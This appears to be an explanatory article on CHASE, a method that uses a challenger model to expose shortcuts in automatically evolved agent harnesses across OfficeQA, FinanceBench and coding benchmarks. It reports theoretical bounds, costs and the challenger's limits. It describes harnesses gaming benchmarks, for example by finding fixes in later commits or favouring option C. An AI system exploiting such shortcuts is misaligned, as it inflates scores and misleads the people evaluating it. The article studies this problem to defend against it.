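The starting harness scored 68.0% on the released version of the 76 sealed questions and 64.5% on the changed version. HarnessEvolve scored 69.3% and 67.1%, and CHASE scored 68.9% and 68.0%. Both methods beat the starting harness by more on the changed version, so the change exposed no shortcut in either. On 90 questions about a separate set of documents, CHASE scored 30.4%, HarnessEvolve 24.1% and the starting harness 27.0%. The interval for CHASE's lead over HarnessEvolve is 0.4 to 12.6 points, but its lead over the starting harness could be due to chance.

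FinanceBench asks about company filings. On 45 sealed questions, CHASE scored 78.2% and the starting harness 76.9%. After the archived change, they scored 76.4% and 74.7%. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. The change added to every search result a field giving a boundary offset of −10 lines, although the text and line numbers had not moved. An agent that read this field might reasonably look ten lines away from the right place. The change passed all the checks, but it is closer to misleading information than to a neutral format change.

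### A guarantee that needs thousands of tasks

Zhu and colleagues prove that a finite archive can limit how much of a gain depends on shortcuts, including shortcuts that no single archived change removes. Suppose that applying $K$ archived changes one after another would remove every shortcut. Let $\hat\Gamma$ be the largest lost gain measured under any version in the archive, $m$ the number of those versions, counting the released one, and $n$ the number of sealed tasks. With probability at least $1-\alpha/2$, the gain that depends on shortcuts is at most

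$$K\left(\hat\Gamma+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4m/\alpha)}{n}}\right)+(K-1)\rho.$$

The square root is a margin for sampling error. The term $\rho$ covers changes that do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects.

The proof assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population and that nobody alters the harness or the archive after opening the sealed tasks. It also assumes that the archived changes can combine to remove every shortcut. Nobody can check this last assumption outside a synthetic benchmark, because doing so requires knowing all the shortcuts.

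Even if the assumptions hold, the margin is very large with a realistic number of tasks. For OfficeQA, with 76 sealed questions, two versions and 95% confidence, it is 68 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 tasks.

By another of their theorems, if the challenger's best change in a round fails confirmation, no valid change would destroy much more of the gain than the limit allows. The theorem assumes that the challenger has found the most damaging permitted change, but the real challenger writes eight proposals and the loop tests two.

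Looking for shortcuts also makes the search use more tokens. On OfficeQA, CHASE used 689 million tokens, 2.43 times as many as HarnessCompass, from which it takes its proposer. HarnessEvolve used 574 million. Each archived change adds another evaluation of every candidate, so token use rises as the archive grows. The finished harness doesn't necessarily use more tokens, and on the coding tasks CHASE's harness used 22% fewer than the starting one.

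### Which regularities a program may use

The seven checks can show that a change leaves the task intact, but not whether it was legitimate for the harness to rely on what changed. Zhu and colleagues count a regularity as a shortcut if the task doesn't require it and nothing guarantees it outside the benchmark. Examples of shortcuts are finding the fix in a project's later commits and preferring option C on a multiple-choice test because it is often right. Learning how the project runs its tests, or writing answers in the format the test requires, is adaptation.

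They make an exception for anything that a deployment guarantees, such as the name and nesting of a field in a tool's output. Developers can exclude such features from the changes the challenger may make. The archived OfficeQA change altered both the name and nesting of a field, so it reveals a weakness only for a company whose search tool may change its format.

Looking for units first in the line before a table is a similar shortcut. The Treasury itself often prints them there, so the rule would help an analyst who reads only Treasury Bulletins, but it would be a liability in a product for financial documents in general.

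The people who will deploy the agent have to decide which task features are guaranteed, since only they know what will stay the same in use. They should list these features before the search starts, because once a large gain turns out to depend on a feature, developers have an incentive to declare it guaranteed.

### What the challenger can miss

The challenger is not allowed to change the scoring, so it could not have exposed the faulty handling of formulas in SpreadsheetBench and would miss the compulsory grid in Meta-Harness's legal harness, which suits a grader that checks one criterion at a time. It is also not allowed to change the questions, so it could not remove the "stronger result" option from LiveMathematicianBench. Zeng and colleagues found the faults in SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench because they were free to question the grader and the questions.

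The permitted changes can be narrow. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the challenger could frame the issue text, reverse the fields of command output, or do both. The harness in the earlier example looked for every fault in the most recently edited file, and that rule would still work after any of these changes.

The challenger may also share the proposer's blind spots because both used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol on OfficeQA and Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding tasks.

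A shortcut behind a small gain is hard to detect. After the OfficeQA search, Zhu and colleagues reversed the order of table columns by hand, moving each heading with its data. CHASE's final harness had led the starting one by 0.88 points on the sealed questions, but the two tied when the columns were reversed. The final harness still met the 5-point limit, which a harness with so small a gain would fail only if it fell more than 4 points behind the starting one. The difference is far too small to show whether the final harness relied on column order or was no better than the starting one.
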